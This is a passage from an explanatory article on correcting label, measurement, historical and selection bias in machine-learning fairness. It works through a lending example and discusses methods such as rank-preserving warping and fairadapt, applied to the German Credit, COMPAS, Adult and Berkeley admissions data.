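The right model depends on what the lender will know about future applicants. Suppose its old files contain the faulty employment field, but new applicants bring a letter from their employer. The lender then needs the repayment rate for each true employment status, which is 80% for steady workers and 30% for everyone else. It can use the flip rate to estimate these rates from the old files, and then discard both the flip rate and A. An ordinary model trained on the old files with A as an input would give applicants from group A=1 who lack steady work a 47% chance of repaying, instead of the correct 30%.

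If new applicants fill in the same faulty form, 47% is the right score for that record. An ordinary model with A as an input learns this score from past repayments, without anyone specifying a flip rate. So if the form stays the same and there are enough records from each group, the bias model adds little to the forecast.

Knowing the flip rate becomes useful again when the form changes. Suppose the lender improves the form so that it misses only a tenth of the steady workers in group A=1. The file would then list 46% of the group as not steady, and the correct score for those applicants would fall to 37%. The lender could calculate this score immediately from the new flip rate, while the ordinary model would keep predicting 47% until it had been trained on enough new loans.

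Adriaensen and colleagues tested their correction for measurement bias only in the case where true features become available. They trained on synthetic data with distorted features and tested on undistorted ones. When given the correct flip rates, their method was nearly as accurate as a model trained on undistorted data. They did not test how well it scores people whose records are still wrong.

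### Biased questions and real differences in ability

Test designers have studied the same problem since the 1960s. They want to measure an ability that nobody can observe, and each question, or "item", is an imperfect record of it. An item has differential item functioning if people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly:

P(correct | ability=θ, A=1) ≠ P(correct | ability=θ, A=0) for some θ.

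Impact is a real difference in ability between groups. The lending example has no impact, because 60% of each group has steady work. But the employment field functions differently for the two groups, since it lists all the steady workers in one group as steady but only two thirds of those in the other.

Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, discuss two mathematics questions. The first, about basketball, appeared on a 1987 SAT, the American college admission test. It had the test's largest gap between the sexes, with about 27% more boys than girls answering it correctly. That gap alone does not prove bias, because boys might have been better at algebra. Suk and Lyu cite research that the sexes are generally comparable in algebra, and therefore attribute the gap to familiarity with the sport. The second question, from a 2019 New York State algebra exam, required students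 to know how many wheels bicycles and tricycles have. Students still learning English might not know the words, which would be item bias, but they might also have learned less algebra from lessons in English, which would be impact. The question could involve both.

If one group does worse on every question, its members may have less of the ability being tested, or every question may be biased against them. The same answers can fit either explanation. *Statistical Inference for Covariate-Adjusted and Interpretable Generalized Factor Model* (Ouyang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) proposes mathematical conditions that rule out such alternative explanations in large tests. The usual practical solution is to estimate ability from "anchor items" that experts already accept as fair. If the anchors are biased against a group, its ability will look too low, and a fair question may appear to favour the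 group.

Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, uses a causal graph to separate two paths from group to answer. The direct path is unfair, while the path through ability is permissible because the test is meant to measure ability. This is a reasonable rule for judging a question, but it can't determine whether the difference in ability results from unfair schooling, which would be historical bias.

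Suk and Lyu also want to avoid asking how a girl would have answered if she had been a boy, so they split group membership into components that someone could change. For the basketball question, the component is exposure to the sport, which a short lesson on the rules could change. For the bicycle question, they separate knowledge of the words, which a vocabulary session could change, from understanding of mathematics lessons, which teaching in the student's first language could change. Their method assumes that each component matches group membership exactly, so that every boy has high exposure to basketball and every girl has low exposure. They think this probably held in the 1980s, but the assumption seems too strong even for that period.

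The approach works better for maternity leave, because the lender can observe the component directly. It can divide days worked by the days the applicant was not on leave, instead of adjusting every woman's score. The woman who spent a year on leave then gets the same result as her colleague, and women who took no leave get no adjustment.

### Using several measures of the same trait

Often nobody knows whether there is an error, or which component caused it. Jacobs and Wallach suggest borrowing two kinds of checks from the social sciences, for reliability and validity. Reliability is roughly precision, and a lender can test it by measuring the same people twice. Validity is closer to freedom from systematic error. Measuring twice would not reveal the problem with maternity leave, because the lender would count the same days and get the same misleading total.

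A better check compares days worked with another sign of job stability, such as the type of contract, separately for women and men. If women with permanent contracts have fewer recorded days than men with permanent contracts, one of the two measures works differently for women and men. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between measures is weak evidence if they share a flaw. For example, months of pension contributions might fall during leave, as days worked do.

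Latent-variable models combine such measures formally. They treat the trait as an unobserved cause of all the measures and assume that, once the trait is known, the errors in different measures are unrelated. With three measures U, V and W in a linear model, the part of W's variance that comes from the trait is

cov(W,U) × cov(W,V) / cov(U,V).

Suppose all three have a variance of 1, W correlates 0.6 with U and 0.5 with V, and U and V correlate 0.5 with each other. The trait then accounts for 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 60% of the variance in W, and the rest is error. The lender could calculate this for each group to find out whether a measure is noisier for one of them. It could not detect a constant shift this way, because adding the same amount to everyone's value in a group leaves the covariances within that group unchanged. To detect a shift, it needs at least one measure that it trusts to work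 equally well in both groups, like an anchor item.

Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, applied such a model to an outcome rather than a feature, using the American health cost data. After they adjusted a cost-based risk score for race, black patients still had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score, though the difference was slightly smaller. When they then treated health as a latent variable behind several measures, including costs and chronic conditions, the difference largely disappeared.

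The result depends on the errors being unrelated, which is doubtful for these data because costs and recorded diagnoses both fall when patients see a doctor less often. The model would attribute that shared error to health. Measuring the true value in a sample of people, as Pearl suggests, avoids this assumption. For the lender, that means checking the employment of some applicants in both groups, including those whose records look correct.

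## Correcting historical bias

Correcting label or measurement bias brings the data closer to the facts, but under historical bias the data already match them. In the lending example, 40% of group A=1 have steady work and 50% repay, and the lender's data record both accurately. A correction replaces these data with an estimate of what the applicants would be like if employers had not discriminated.

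### The same score with a different meaning

An applicant from group A=1 without steady work gets the same corrected score as under measurement bias, 47%. The difference appears when the loans fall due. Of every 100 people in group A=1, the file lists 60 as lacking steady work:

| If the lender lends to all 60 | Measurement bias | Historical bias |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected score | 47% | 47% |
| Repayments the score implies | 28 | 28 |
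| Actual repayments | 28 | 18 |

A lender with a cut-off of 45% would approve all 60, expect 32 defaults and get 42. Its owners, its other borrowers or the government would have to bear the ten extra losses. The correction is therefore a policy of redress, and it is a less accurate forecast than the uncorrected 30%. Adriaensen and colleagues similarly describe its purpose as giving people who suffered discrimination more opportunities despite their lower income.

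A lender that adopts such a policy can use the 47% to decide who gets a loan, but should use the 30% to decide how much money to set aside for defaults.

### When the link from features to outcome stays the same

Adriaensen and colleagues point out that the correction is simpler if features lead to outcomes in the same way in both worlds. The lending example meets this condition because discrimination there changes how many people have steady work but not how steady work affects repayment.

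The lender can then train an ordinary classifier on the uncorrected data, because the relation it learns also holds in the unbiased world. The lender applies the correction only when scoring a new applicant, by averaging the classifier's predictions over the features the applicant might have had in that world.

The condition fails if discrimination also affects repayment in other ways. Suppose that employers pay members of group A=1 less for the same work, and that this causes 10% of those who would otherwise repay to default. Then 72% of steady workers in the group repay, as do 27% of its other members. Averaging these rates gives an applicant without steady work a score of 42%, which still reflects the effect of low pay. For such cases, Adriaensen and colleagues suggest adding the label bias correction to the feature correction. With a flip rate of 10% on the outcome, the label correction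 recovers repayment rates of 0.72 / 0.9 = 80% and 0.27 / 0.9 = 30%, and the score is 47% again. But the lender now needs two flip rates, and both depend on what would happen without discrimination, which nobody has observed.

There is often reason to doubt that features would affect the outcome in the same way without historical bias. In *What is Fairness?*, Bothmann and colleagues note that income and place of residence might affect reoffending differently in a world where ethnicity affected neither.

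### Moving people to the same rank in another group

Flip rates suit features with two values, but income can take thousands. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker (2023), in *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*, propose a form of warping that uses ranks instead. They assume that someone who earns more than 40% of comparable people in their own group would, without discrimination, earn more than 40% of comparable people in a reference group, usually the advantaged one. The procedure has seven steps:

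1. For each group, fit a model that predicts the feature from confounders such as age.
2. Subtract the prediction from each person's actual value. The difference is the person's residual.
3. Find the rank of that residual within the person's own group.
4. Take the residual at the same rank in the reference group and add it to the reference group's prediction for someone with the same confounders. The sum is the warped value.
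5. Repeat this for every feature that A influences, and then for the outcome, where the reference group's prediction uses the warped features.
6. Train the final model on the warped data, without A.
7. Warp the features of each new applicant before scoring them. The outcome is still unknown, so it needs no warping.

For instance, suppose that a 30-year-old in group A=1 earns £1,900 a month and has defaulted on a loan. With invented predictions and ranks, the lender would warp this record as follows:

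| | Monthly income | Repayment (1 = repaid) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual value | £1,900 | 0 |
| Prediction for group A=1 | £2,000 | 0.45 |
| Residual | −£100 | −0.45 |
| Share of group A=1 at or below that residual | 40% | 20% |
| Residual at the same rank in group A=0 | −£150 | −0.55 |
| Prediction for group A=0 | £2,600 | 0.65, at the warped income |
| Warped value | £2,450 | 0.10 |

The lender rounds the warped outcome, so this record still counts as a default. A warped outcome above 0.5 would have made it a repayment. A new applicant of the same age, group and income would also enter the final model with an income of £2,450. If that model predicts 65% for that income, the applicant's score rises from 45% to 65%.

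Bothmann and colleagues see it as an advantage that the procedure never changes anyone's sex or ethnicity. It changes only the effects of these attributes, so the analyst does not have to say what a woman would have been like as a man.

### How fairadapt differs

An older method, fairadapt, also keeps ranks. *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (Plečko and Meinshausen, 2019) illustrates it with a loan applicant whose sex affects her education and her salary. If she has more education than 60% of women, fairadapt assigns her the level that exceeds 60% of men's. It then finds the rank of her salary among women with her actual education, and gives her the salary at that rank among men with her assigned education. Plečko and Meinshausen do describe the result as what her attributes would have been had she been male. Fairadapt differs from rank-preserving warping mostly in this interpretation,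 since the analyst can restore her recorded sex afterwards, as Leininger and colleagues note.

The methods differ more in how they estimate ranks. fairadapt uses quantile regression forests, which combine many decision trees to estimate a feature's whole distribution. Rank-preserving warping estimates only averages and assumes that residuals are spread similarly for everyone in a group. This is simpler, but it gives wrong ranks if, for example, incomes vary much more among 50-year-olds than among 20-year-olds.

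With a yes-or-no feature, many people share the same value and have no natural rank, so fairadapt assigns their adjusted values by lottery. In the lending example, 60% of group A=1 and 40% of group A=0 lack steady work, so each person in group A=1 who lacks it receives it with probability (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 1/3. Of every 100 people in group A=1, 60 lack steady work. On average, 20 of them then get a score of 80% and the other 40 get 30%. Averaging instead gives all 60 a score of 47%. With a cut-off of 50%, the lottery produces 20 loans and averaging produces none, but only about 7 of the 20 loans would go to people whom employers had turned away. Plečko and Meinshausen defend the lottery because averages cannot separate people with identical records, and suggest that it might be acceptable as positive discrimination.

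Rank-preserving warping still ranks people by their residuals, which depend on how likely their value was. Among women with small savings, those whose age made small savings most probable have the lowest residuals, so they move to the better value first. This ranking fails if everyone in a group has the same prediction. In the lending example, all 60 people without steady work share one rank, so the rule as written would give them all steady work. The method therefore needs a variable such as age to tell people apart.

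fairadapt can also leave a feature unchanged if the analyst considers the influence of A on it fair. Kilbertus and colleagues call such a feature a "resolving variable". Plečko and Meinshausen suggest that physical strength could be one when hiring for a physical job, but not when choosing students for an athletics programme. If there are resolving variables, the analyst must not train on warped features with unwarped outcomes. The outcomes would still contain the effect of A, and the model could use a resolving variable to guess people's group, even if that variable had no influence on the outcome.

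### Simulated applicants and German Credit

Bothmann and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated loan applicants, for whom they could also generate the true fair world. In their graph, sex and age affect the size of the loan, whether the applicant has only small savings, and credit risk. They ran 1,000 simulations, each with 10,000 applicants for training and 1,000 for testing. Women made up 31% of the applicants. They then repeated the test on data in which sex also affected age, an effect that neither method took into account.

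| | Real data | Rank-preserving warping | fairadapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in average predictions, correct graph | 11.2 points | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Gap in average predictions, arrow missing | 17.2 points | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Correlation with ranks in the true fair world, correct graph | | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Both methods almost closed the gap when the causal graph was correct. Rank-preserving warping was better at identifying who had lost most, but the comparison favoured it because its models had the same mathematical form as the equations that generated the data, while fairadapt had to learn that form.

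The German Credit experiment used the same graph, with 800 applicants for training and 200 for testing. The predicted chance of being a good risk rose for every woman in the test set and stayed about the same on average for men. It rose most for women in their early twenties with small savings. One of them, aged 22, had asked for a loan of 1,567 marks. Warping changed her savings to the better category and her loan to 2,095 marks, which raised her predicted chance from 58% to 79%.

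Bothmann and colleagues conclude that young women suffered the most discrimination. The order in which the method moves people may explain part of this result, since the young are probably the most likely to have small savings. It is also strange that the method can assess a woman for a larger loan than she wanted, because women asked for smaller loans than comparable men. Removing every effect of sex treats this difference in loan size as a harm, although it might be a preference.

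Accuracy was 71% for both sexes with real data. After rank-preserving warping it was 75% for women and 70% for men, and after fairadapt it was 69% and 72%. These numbers don't show which method is better, because each model was tested against outcomes from its own world.

### COMPAS

In *What is Fairness?*, Bothmann and colleagues applied rank-preserving warping to the COMPAS data, with white defendants as the reference group. Their graph has arrows from ethnicity to the number of prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and reoffending within two years, with age and sex as confounders. They trained on 80% of the data. On the remaining 20%, the predicted risk of reoffending fell by an average of 9.2 percentage points for non-white defendants and 0.5 points for white defendants, though it rose for 24% of the non-white defendants.

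| | Prior offences | After warping | Predicted reoffending | After warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white man, 63 | 23 | 15 | 83% | 30% |
| Non-white man, 54 | 0 | 0 | 15% | 22% |
| White woman, 50 | 30 | 30 | 94% | 53% |

The white woman's prediction changed even though warping left her record the same. In the final model, each prior offence adds 0.05 to the log-odds of reoffending, instead of 0.15 in the original model. This smaller effect also accounts for much of the change for the 63-year-old man. With the original model, reducing his prior offences from 23 to 15 would lower his prediction only to about 60%.

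The weaker effect of prior offences might be a feature of a fairer world or a side effect of the method. Among non-white defendants who reoffended, those with long records had the highest predicted risk and therefore the lowest residuals. Their outcomes are thus the first that the method can change to "did not reoffend", which weakens the link between long records and reoffending. Someone would have to rule out this side effect before a court relied on such predictions. Bothmann and colleagues present the experiment only as an illustration.

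Plečko and Meinshausen also tried fairadapt on COMPAS. For five non-white men aged 30, it changed the number of prior offences from 4, 8, 15, 17 and 20 to 3, 5, 9, 13 and 11. The man with 20 moved below the man with 17, probably because the method first removed two juvenile felonies from his record and then ranked him among people with the reduced record. Over 20 random splits of the data, only one competing method did better than fairadapt on accuracy and equal prediction rates together, and only slightly.

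The count of prior offences could reflect measurement bias as well as historical bias, because the records also depend on where the police patrol. Warping lowers the count in either case, but this makes it more accurate only if it was too high.

### Measuring what each person lost

*Privilege Scores* uses the same methods for diagnosis. A privilege score is a person's prediction from real data minus their prediction in the fair world. An applicant from group A=1 without steady work has a score of 0.30 − 0.467, or about −17 points. To get a confidence interval, the researchers draw many random samples from the data and repeat the whole procedure on each. They also divide the score among the paths that lead from A to the features.

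In 14,758 mortgage applications from Louisiana in 2022, non-white applicants had an average score of −25 points. Only about 7 of those points came through loan size, loan purpose and the applicant's debts, the three features on paths from race. Direct discrimination could explain the rest, but so could features missing from the graph, such as credit history. The outcome was whether the lender granted the loan, so the score reflects lenders' decisions, not repayment.

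Among 22,407 law students, black students' average score for passing the bar exam was −15 points, and 11 of those points came through results on the law school admission test. The researchers conclude that policies for racial equality should aim to equalise these test results. That would address the cause earlier in life, but raising test scores would help only if it also improved what the test measures.

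### What has to be true

**The graph must be correct.** In the simulation, one missing arrow left a gap of 3.6 to 5.6 points. The sample can introduce such arrows. In Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people used to predict income, women are more likely than men to be in their early twenties and more likely to be black. Sex does not cause age or race, so Plečko and Meinshausen attributed these differences to the sampling. They kept only white people and matched the ages of men and women, which left 26,052 people.

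Leininger and colleagues propose a check for data whose fair world is unknown. They trained models on real data, pushing them increasingly towards equal average predictions for both groups. This made the models less accurate on real test data, but it should make them more accurate on successfully warped test data, where the groups have equal outcomes. Both methods passed on 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin, where lenders had approved 67.9% of white and 48.6% of black applicants. The check can show that some effect of A remains, but a method that equalised outcomes in the wrong way could also pass, so passing does not show that the resulting world is plausible.

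**The data must include the common causes of features and outcome.** Suppose cautious people save more and are more likely to repay. If the data do not include caution, the model's estimate of the effect of savings will include some of the effect of caution, and warping someone's savings will raise their prediction too much. The increase from 58% to 79% for the young woman in German Credit depends on this assumption. Plečko and Meinshausen admit that readers may doubt the assumption for COMPAS.

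**Ranks must carry over.** No data can test this, because nobody sees the same person in both worlds. Plečko and Meinshausen argue that keeping ranks changes the data as little as possible, and that many influences on a person, such as their parents, would be the same in both worlds. However, discrimination doesn't affect everyone in a group equally. If an employer denied one woman a promotion because of her sex, and another woman of the same age never applied for one, the first may now earn less than the second. Warping raises both incomes but keeps the first woman below the second.

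Plečko and Meinshausen prove that fairadapt makes predictions equally distributed across groups even if its assumption about ranks is false, as long as the causal graph is correct and has no resolving variables. A mistake about ranks therefore affects which members of a group receive redress more than how much the group receives.

**Someone must choose the reference group.** Either choice closes the gap, but it may change every prediction. In the lending example, 60 of every 100 people in group A=0 actually repay, and 50 of every 100 in group A=1. With group A=0 as the reference, the lender expects 60 repayments per 100 people in each group, which is too many for group A=1. With group A=1 as the reference, it treats a third of the steady workers in group A=0 as if they lacked steady work and expects 50 in each group, which is too few for group A=0.

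Bothmann and colleagues recommend warping the smaller group towards the larger one because the larger group provides more data. This is a good statistical reason, but if the lender uses a fixed cut-off, the choice also affects who bears the burden of the correction. Plečko and Meinshausen suggest predicting with each group as the reference and averaging the results, which would share the adjustment between the groups.

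### Preserving or transforming bias

*Privilege Scores* classes warping as a bias-transforming method, using a distinction that Wachter and colleagues drew in 2021 between bias-preserving and bias-transforming methods. Bias-preserving methods, such as equalised odds, treat present circumstances as neutral and are designed to avoid making society more unequal than it is. Under historical bias, a lender that predicted every repayment correctly would satisfy equalised odds while lending to 60 of every 100 people in group A=0 and 50 in group A=1. Bias-transforming methods treat present circumstances as partly the result of injustice and are designed to correct for it. Their aim is what lawyers call substantive equality, as opposed to formal equality.

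The main argument for redress is that people in group A=1 are not responsible for having been turned away by employers, yet a lender that relies on accurate forecasts disadvantages them again because of it. Bothmann and colleagues write in *What is Fairness?* that a society may decide to bear such consequences itself instead of leaving them to the individual. Credit may also help people recover from earlier discrimination, for example by letting them start a business when nobody will hire them.

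One objection to redressing past discrimination by adjusting a model's predictions is that the wrong party may pay for it, since the lender or its other customers would bear the losses for discrimination by employers. In court, underestimating someone's risk could lead to a crime against someone else, so such an adjustment is much harder to defend there than in lending.

Redress through loans can also harm the people it is meant to help. Of the 60 applicants without steady work, 42 would default, and a default can leave them with debts and a worse credit record. Plečko and Meinshausen warn that little is known about the long-term effects of fairness criteria on the affected groups. The correction is also as poorly targeted as under measurement bias, because it treats the 20 people who lost a job to discrimination the same as the other 40.

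These objections are weaker if the decision to provide redress is explicit rather than hidden in a model's output of 47%. A government could, for instance, guarantee loans to group A=1, so that the public bears the extra losses and the lender still knows the real risk. It could also offer smaller loans or easier repayment terms, which would reduce the harm from defaults.

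## Telling the mechanisms apart from data

The corrections for label, measurement and historical bias all assume that the lender knows which one it is dealing with. In the lending example, the records of group A=0 match the unbiased world, so the lender can look for the ways in which group A=1 differs from them:

| Group A=1 in the file | Steady work | Good labels, steady work | Good labels, no steady work | Good labels, everyone |
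|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased world (same as group A=0) | 60% | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| Label bias | 60% | 48% | 18% | 36% |
| Measurement bias | 40% | 80% | 47% | 60% |
| Historical bias | 40% | 80% | 30% | 50% |

Each mechanism leaves something equal across the groups:

- Under label bias, steady work is equally common in both groups (X ⊥ A), but people with the same work have fewer good labels in group A=1.
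- Under measurement bias, both groups have the same overall share of good labels (Y ⊥ A). Group A=1 appears to have less steady work, yet those listed as lacking it repay more often than their counterparts in group A=0.
- Under historical bias, people with the same work repay equally often in both groups (Ỹ ⊥ A | X̃). Group A=1 repays less often overall only because fewer of its members have steady work.

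With enough records, the lender could read the mechanism off these figures, as long as the two groups are alike in the unbiased world.

### The same figures without the bias

Suppose that no employer discriminates, but many members of group A=1 are students who prefer casual jobs. Only 40% of the group have steady work. Of those with steady work, 80% repay, compared with 30% of those without it. These are exactly the figures for historical bias. Data on more applicants would not distinguish the two explanations, because they differ only in why people lack steady work, which the file does not record. If the lender applied the correction for historical bias, it would compensate students for discrimination that never happened.

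The other two patterns also have alternative explanations. The measurement bias figures would also arise if the employment field were right and people without steady work in group A=1 repaid more often because relatives helped them. The label bias figures would also arise if every label were right and the group actually defaulted more often. The lender may have caused those defaults. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Fragility of Fairness* that a bank also sets interest rates, which affect who repays. If higher rates for group A=1 made 40% of its good borrowers default, the file would look the same as it does when officers mislabel them.

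Two causal models are observationally equivalent if they give the same probabilities for everything in the data. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) shows that even different definitions of fairness can be impossible to tell apart from data. One definition requires equal admission rates within each department, another requires that the graph have no arrow from sex to admission, and others concern what would happen if someone changed an applicant's sex. Some are stricter than others, but they all allow exactly the same data, so comparing men's and women's admission rates within each department tests them all.

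This test fails if something unobserved affects both the choice of department and the decision, as Kruskal suspected of applicants' home state. For that case, Bhadane and colleagues use an inequality that Judea Pearl published in 1995. If sex has no direct effect on admission, then for every department d

Σ max P(Y=y, D=d | A=a) ≤ 1,

where the maximum is over the two sexes and the sum is over admission and rejection. The reasoning is that department d would admit some share q of all people if they applied, and q is the same for men and women. The share of either sex who apply and get in is therefore at most q, and the share who apply and are rejected is at most 1 − q.

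If a university had only one department, and it admitted 80% of men and rejected 40% of women, the sum would be 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, so sex must have a direct effect on admission. But none of Berkeley's six largest departments attracted more than a third of the men or of the women, so the sum for each is at most two thirds, whatever its committee decided. These figures therefore could not have been used to detect discrimination if we allow for a hidden common cause.

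### People missing from the file

Selection bias is another possibility. Here every record is accurate, but whether someone appears in the data depends on their group and outcome. The graph is A → K ← Y, where K=1 means the person is in the file, and the lender sees only people with K=1.

Binkytė and colleagues give the example of hiring data that come mainly from labour union records. Suppose that liberals and people who get hired are both more likely to join a union. Many liberals are then in the records whether or not they were hired, while conservatives are there mostly because they were hired. As a result, employers will seem to prefer conservatives even if they ignore politics when hiring.

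*How to be fair?* derives the effect on the labels by assuming that, within a group, selection depends only on the outcome. By Bayes' rule,

P(Y=1 | X=x, A=a, K=1) = P(K=1 | Y=1, A=a) × P(Y=1 | X=x, A=a) / P(K=1 | X=x, A=a).

The same holds for Y=0. Dividing the first equation by the second removes the denominator and leaves

recorded odds = true odds × P(K=1 | Y=1, A=a) / P(K=1 | Y=0, A=a).

The odds of a good label are the number of good labels for each bad one. Suppose a branch serving group A=1 destroyed half its files on repaid loans but kept all its files on defaults. The last factor is then one half. For steady workers, the odds fall from 4 to 2, so 67% seem to repay. For everyone else, the odds fall from 3/7 to 3/14, so 18% seem to repay.

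Of every 100 people in the group, 70 remain in the file, of whom 51% have steady work and 43% have repaid. So the group also appears to have less steady work, although nobody's employment record is wrong. We can test for the two biases because label bias that affects only good labels multiplies both repayment *rates* by the same number, while selection bias multiplies both *odds* by the same number.

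### Conditions that the data can fail

*How to be fair?* works out what biased data must look like under two assumptions about the unbiased world. One is that both groups have the same overall rate of good outcomes. The other is that people with the same features have the same rate regardless of group.

| Assumption about the unbiased world | If there is label bias | If there is selection bias |
|---|---|---|
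| Equal rates overall | The possible true rates for the two groups must overlap | Any data fit |
| Equal rates for people with the same features | Plotting one group's recorded rates against the other's must give a straight line | The ratio between the two groups' recorded odds must be the same for all features |

The condition on overlapping rates needs some explanation. Suppose that good borrowers are more likely than bad ones to get good labels. In the label bias example, 48% of steady workers in group A=1 have good labels, so officers must leave at least 48% of good borrowers' labels alone. Since only 36% of the whole group have good labels, at most 0.36 / 0.48 = 75% of its members can be good borrowers. The same argument with bad labels shows that at most 0.64 / 0.82 = 78% can be bad borrowers, so at least 22% are good ones. In general, the true rate for group a lies between

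1 − P(Ỹ=0 | A=a) / max P(Ỹ=0 | X=x, A=a) and P(Ỹ=1 | A=a) / max P(Ỹ=1 | X=x, A=a),

where each maximum is over the values of x. For group A=0, the range is 43% to 75%. The two ranges overlap, so label bias is possible, as it should be.

An invented dataset in *How to be fair?* fails this test:

| Good labels | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's degree | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
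| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |
| Everyone | 45 of 63 | 10 of 37 |
| Possible true rate | exactly 5/7 (71%) | 10/37 to 15/37 (27% to 41%) |

All the men with doctorates have good labels and none of the men with bachelor's degrees do, so officers cannot have changed any man's label in either direction. The men's true rate is therefore the recorded rate, 5/7. The women's true rate is at most (10/37) / (2/3) = 15/37. This is below 5/7, so label bias cannot have produced these data from a world in which men and women have equal true rates.

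This conclusion depends on the recorded rates being close to the true ones, and the women's upper limit comes from only nine people. It also depends on officers not reversing most labels. If they had reversed every man's label, the men's true rate would be 2/7, which is within the women's range.

Under the second assumption, the same data fit label bias. At every level of education, the women's rate is two thirds of the men's, so the points lie on a straight line. If officers rejected a third of the deserving women, for example, then 15 of the 37 women deserved a good label, compared with 45 of the 63 men, because fewer of the women had higher degrees. Selection bias does not fit under this assumption, because the ratio of the women's odds to the men's changes with education. Among people with master's degrees, the odds are 1 for women and 3 for men, a ratio of one third, but among those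 with doctorates they are 2 for women and infinite for men.

The data therefore rule out label bias under one assumption about the unbiased world but not under the other, so a failed test is evidence only against the mechanism and the assumption taken together.

### Why a passed test proves little

An analyst who tested only for label bias with equal overall rates would find it possible in all three files in the lending example. The possible true rates for group A=1 are 29% to 62.5% under historical bias and 25% to 75% under measurement bias, and both overlap the range of 43% to 75% for group A=0.

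The straight-line condition doesn't help here either, because it needs at least three kinds of applicants. Employment has only two values, and any two points lie on a line. The condition on odds is more useful. It correctly rules out selection bias in the label bias file, where group A=1 has 0.23 times the odds of group A=0 among steady workers and 0.51 times among everyone else.

Checking the conditions on real data also requires an accurate rate for every combination of features in each group, and ten two-valued features give 1,024 combinations. The conditions assume that the bias does not depend on these features, so data can also fail them because officers were harsher on, for example, the self-employed. Data that meet the conditions are usually still consistent with many different flip rates.

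*How to be fair?* suggests using the results more loosely. Label bias makes labels less predictable, so if a model's predictions are much less certain for one group, that group's labels are worth checking. An analyst can also change A in each applicant's record and compare the model's scores before and after. If the two sets of scores lie close to a line when plotted against each other, label bias is a plausible explanation, and if the corresponding odds lie close to a line, selection bias is plausible. Such patterns are a good reason to investigate but would not justify a correction by themselves.

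### Learning the graph from the data

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer a graph's arrows from patterns in the data, but different graphs can imply the same patterns. As *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (2022) explains, if A and Y are related but become independent once a third variable is known, no amount of data can determine the direction of all the arrows. The historical bias file, for example, fits A → X̃ → Ỹ, but also A ← X̃ → Ỹ and A ← X̃ ← Ỹ.

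Background knowledge can rule out some of these graphs. A job doesn't change someone's ethnicity, so only A → X̃ → Ỹ remains. But the lender would draw the same graph if the group simply preferred casual jobs. Causal discovery can at best find the arrow from A to employment, so someone still has to explain why the arrow is there.

Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt (2025), in *Causal graphs and fairness in machine learning*, report that such background knowledge makes learned graphs more accurate. They had tested the idea in a 2024 workshop paper, *Combining Fairness and Causal Graphs to Advance Both*, by telling three algorithms that nothing influences a sensitive attribute and that the outcome influences nothing else. The data came from eight known graphs with 5 to 37 variables, in samples of 500 to 10,000 records. The table gives correct and wrong arrows as a percentage of the number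 of true arrows:

| | Correct, no background knowledge | Correct, with it | Wrong, no background knowledge | Wrong, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill climbing (changes arrows while a score improves) | 58% | 73% | 38% | 19% |
| LiNGAM (looks for the direction in which the noise is unrelated to the cause) | 52% | 69% | 98% | 68% |
| PC (uses tests of independence) | 54% | 55% | 33% | 22% |

The best method still missed about a quarter of the arrows, on artificial data that were probably easier than a lender's file.

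Measurement bias is especially hard for these algorithms because the true feature is missing from the data. Cohausz and colleagues describe a professor who discriminates against one gender when grading a course. The grade is also a sign of motivation, which affects whether the student passes a later course. If motivation is not in the data, an algorithm will probably draw an arrow from gender to the later result, with an effect opposite to the one through the grade, although the real graph has no path from gender to that result. Even with background knowledge, hill climbing recognised only about 35% of such cases, and the algorithms often misclassified them as ordinary influence of the sensitive attribute on the outcome.

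Learning less of the graph can make the task easier. Maasch, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination*, look only for the structure relevant to a direct effect, because methods that learn the whole graph can be unstable on limited data. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, find that a partly known graph is as good as a complete one for achieving counterfactual fairness if the sensitive attribute has no causes. That condition is plausible for age but not for religion, which people can change.

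*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) groups the features into clusters, such as all medical results or all physical test scores, and learns only the arrows between clusters, which requires far fewer statistical tests. The direction of some arrows usually remains unknown, so several graphs are possible, and each may require adjusting for different clusters. The method lists the possible sets of clusters to adjust for and trains the model against the one that makes it look most unfair. Chikahara reports a better balance of fairness and accuracy than with earlier methods.

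The guarantee assumes that no unobserved variable affects two of the features. Measurement bias can easily violate this assumption. For instance, real employment is unobserved and may affect both savings and the faulty employment field.

### What a small mistake can do

*Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2023) shows how one wrong arrow in a causal graph can undermine a correction. In its example, race affects education, education affects salary, and salary affects which car someone buys. A common way to make salary predictions counterfactually fair is to use only features that race does not influence, directly or indirectly. If the analyst reverses the last arrow, so that the car affects the salary, the car appears to be unaffected by race. The model then uses it and picks up the influence of race.

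In the other example, the disadvantaged group makes up only 10% of the data. Influences on a smaller group are easier to overlook, and the analyst misses the arrow from race to education. As a result, education and car both look safe to use.

Fawkes and colleagues measure how sensitive a fairness check is to unnoticed bias. They draw a causal graph of the bias and set a limit on its strength, such as the largest share of labels that may be wrong. A solver then searches all the causal models that fit the data and the limit for the highest and lowest possible values of the fairness metric.

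They tested this on a model trained on the Adult income data to satisfy equalised odds. If up to 5% of the labels could be wrong and 5% of the population could be missing, the worst-case violation was as large as the metric allows. One likely reason is that women earning over $50,000 make up less than 4% of that dataset, so errors in 5% of the labels could affect all of them. Real errors are unlikely to fall exactly where they do the most damage, but the calculation shows that the check means little without further assumptions.

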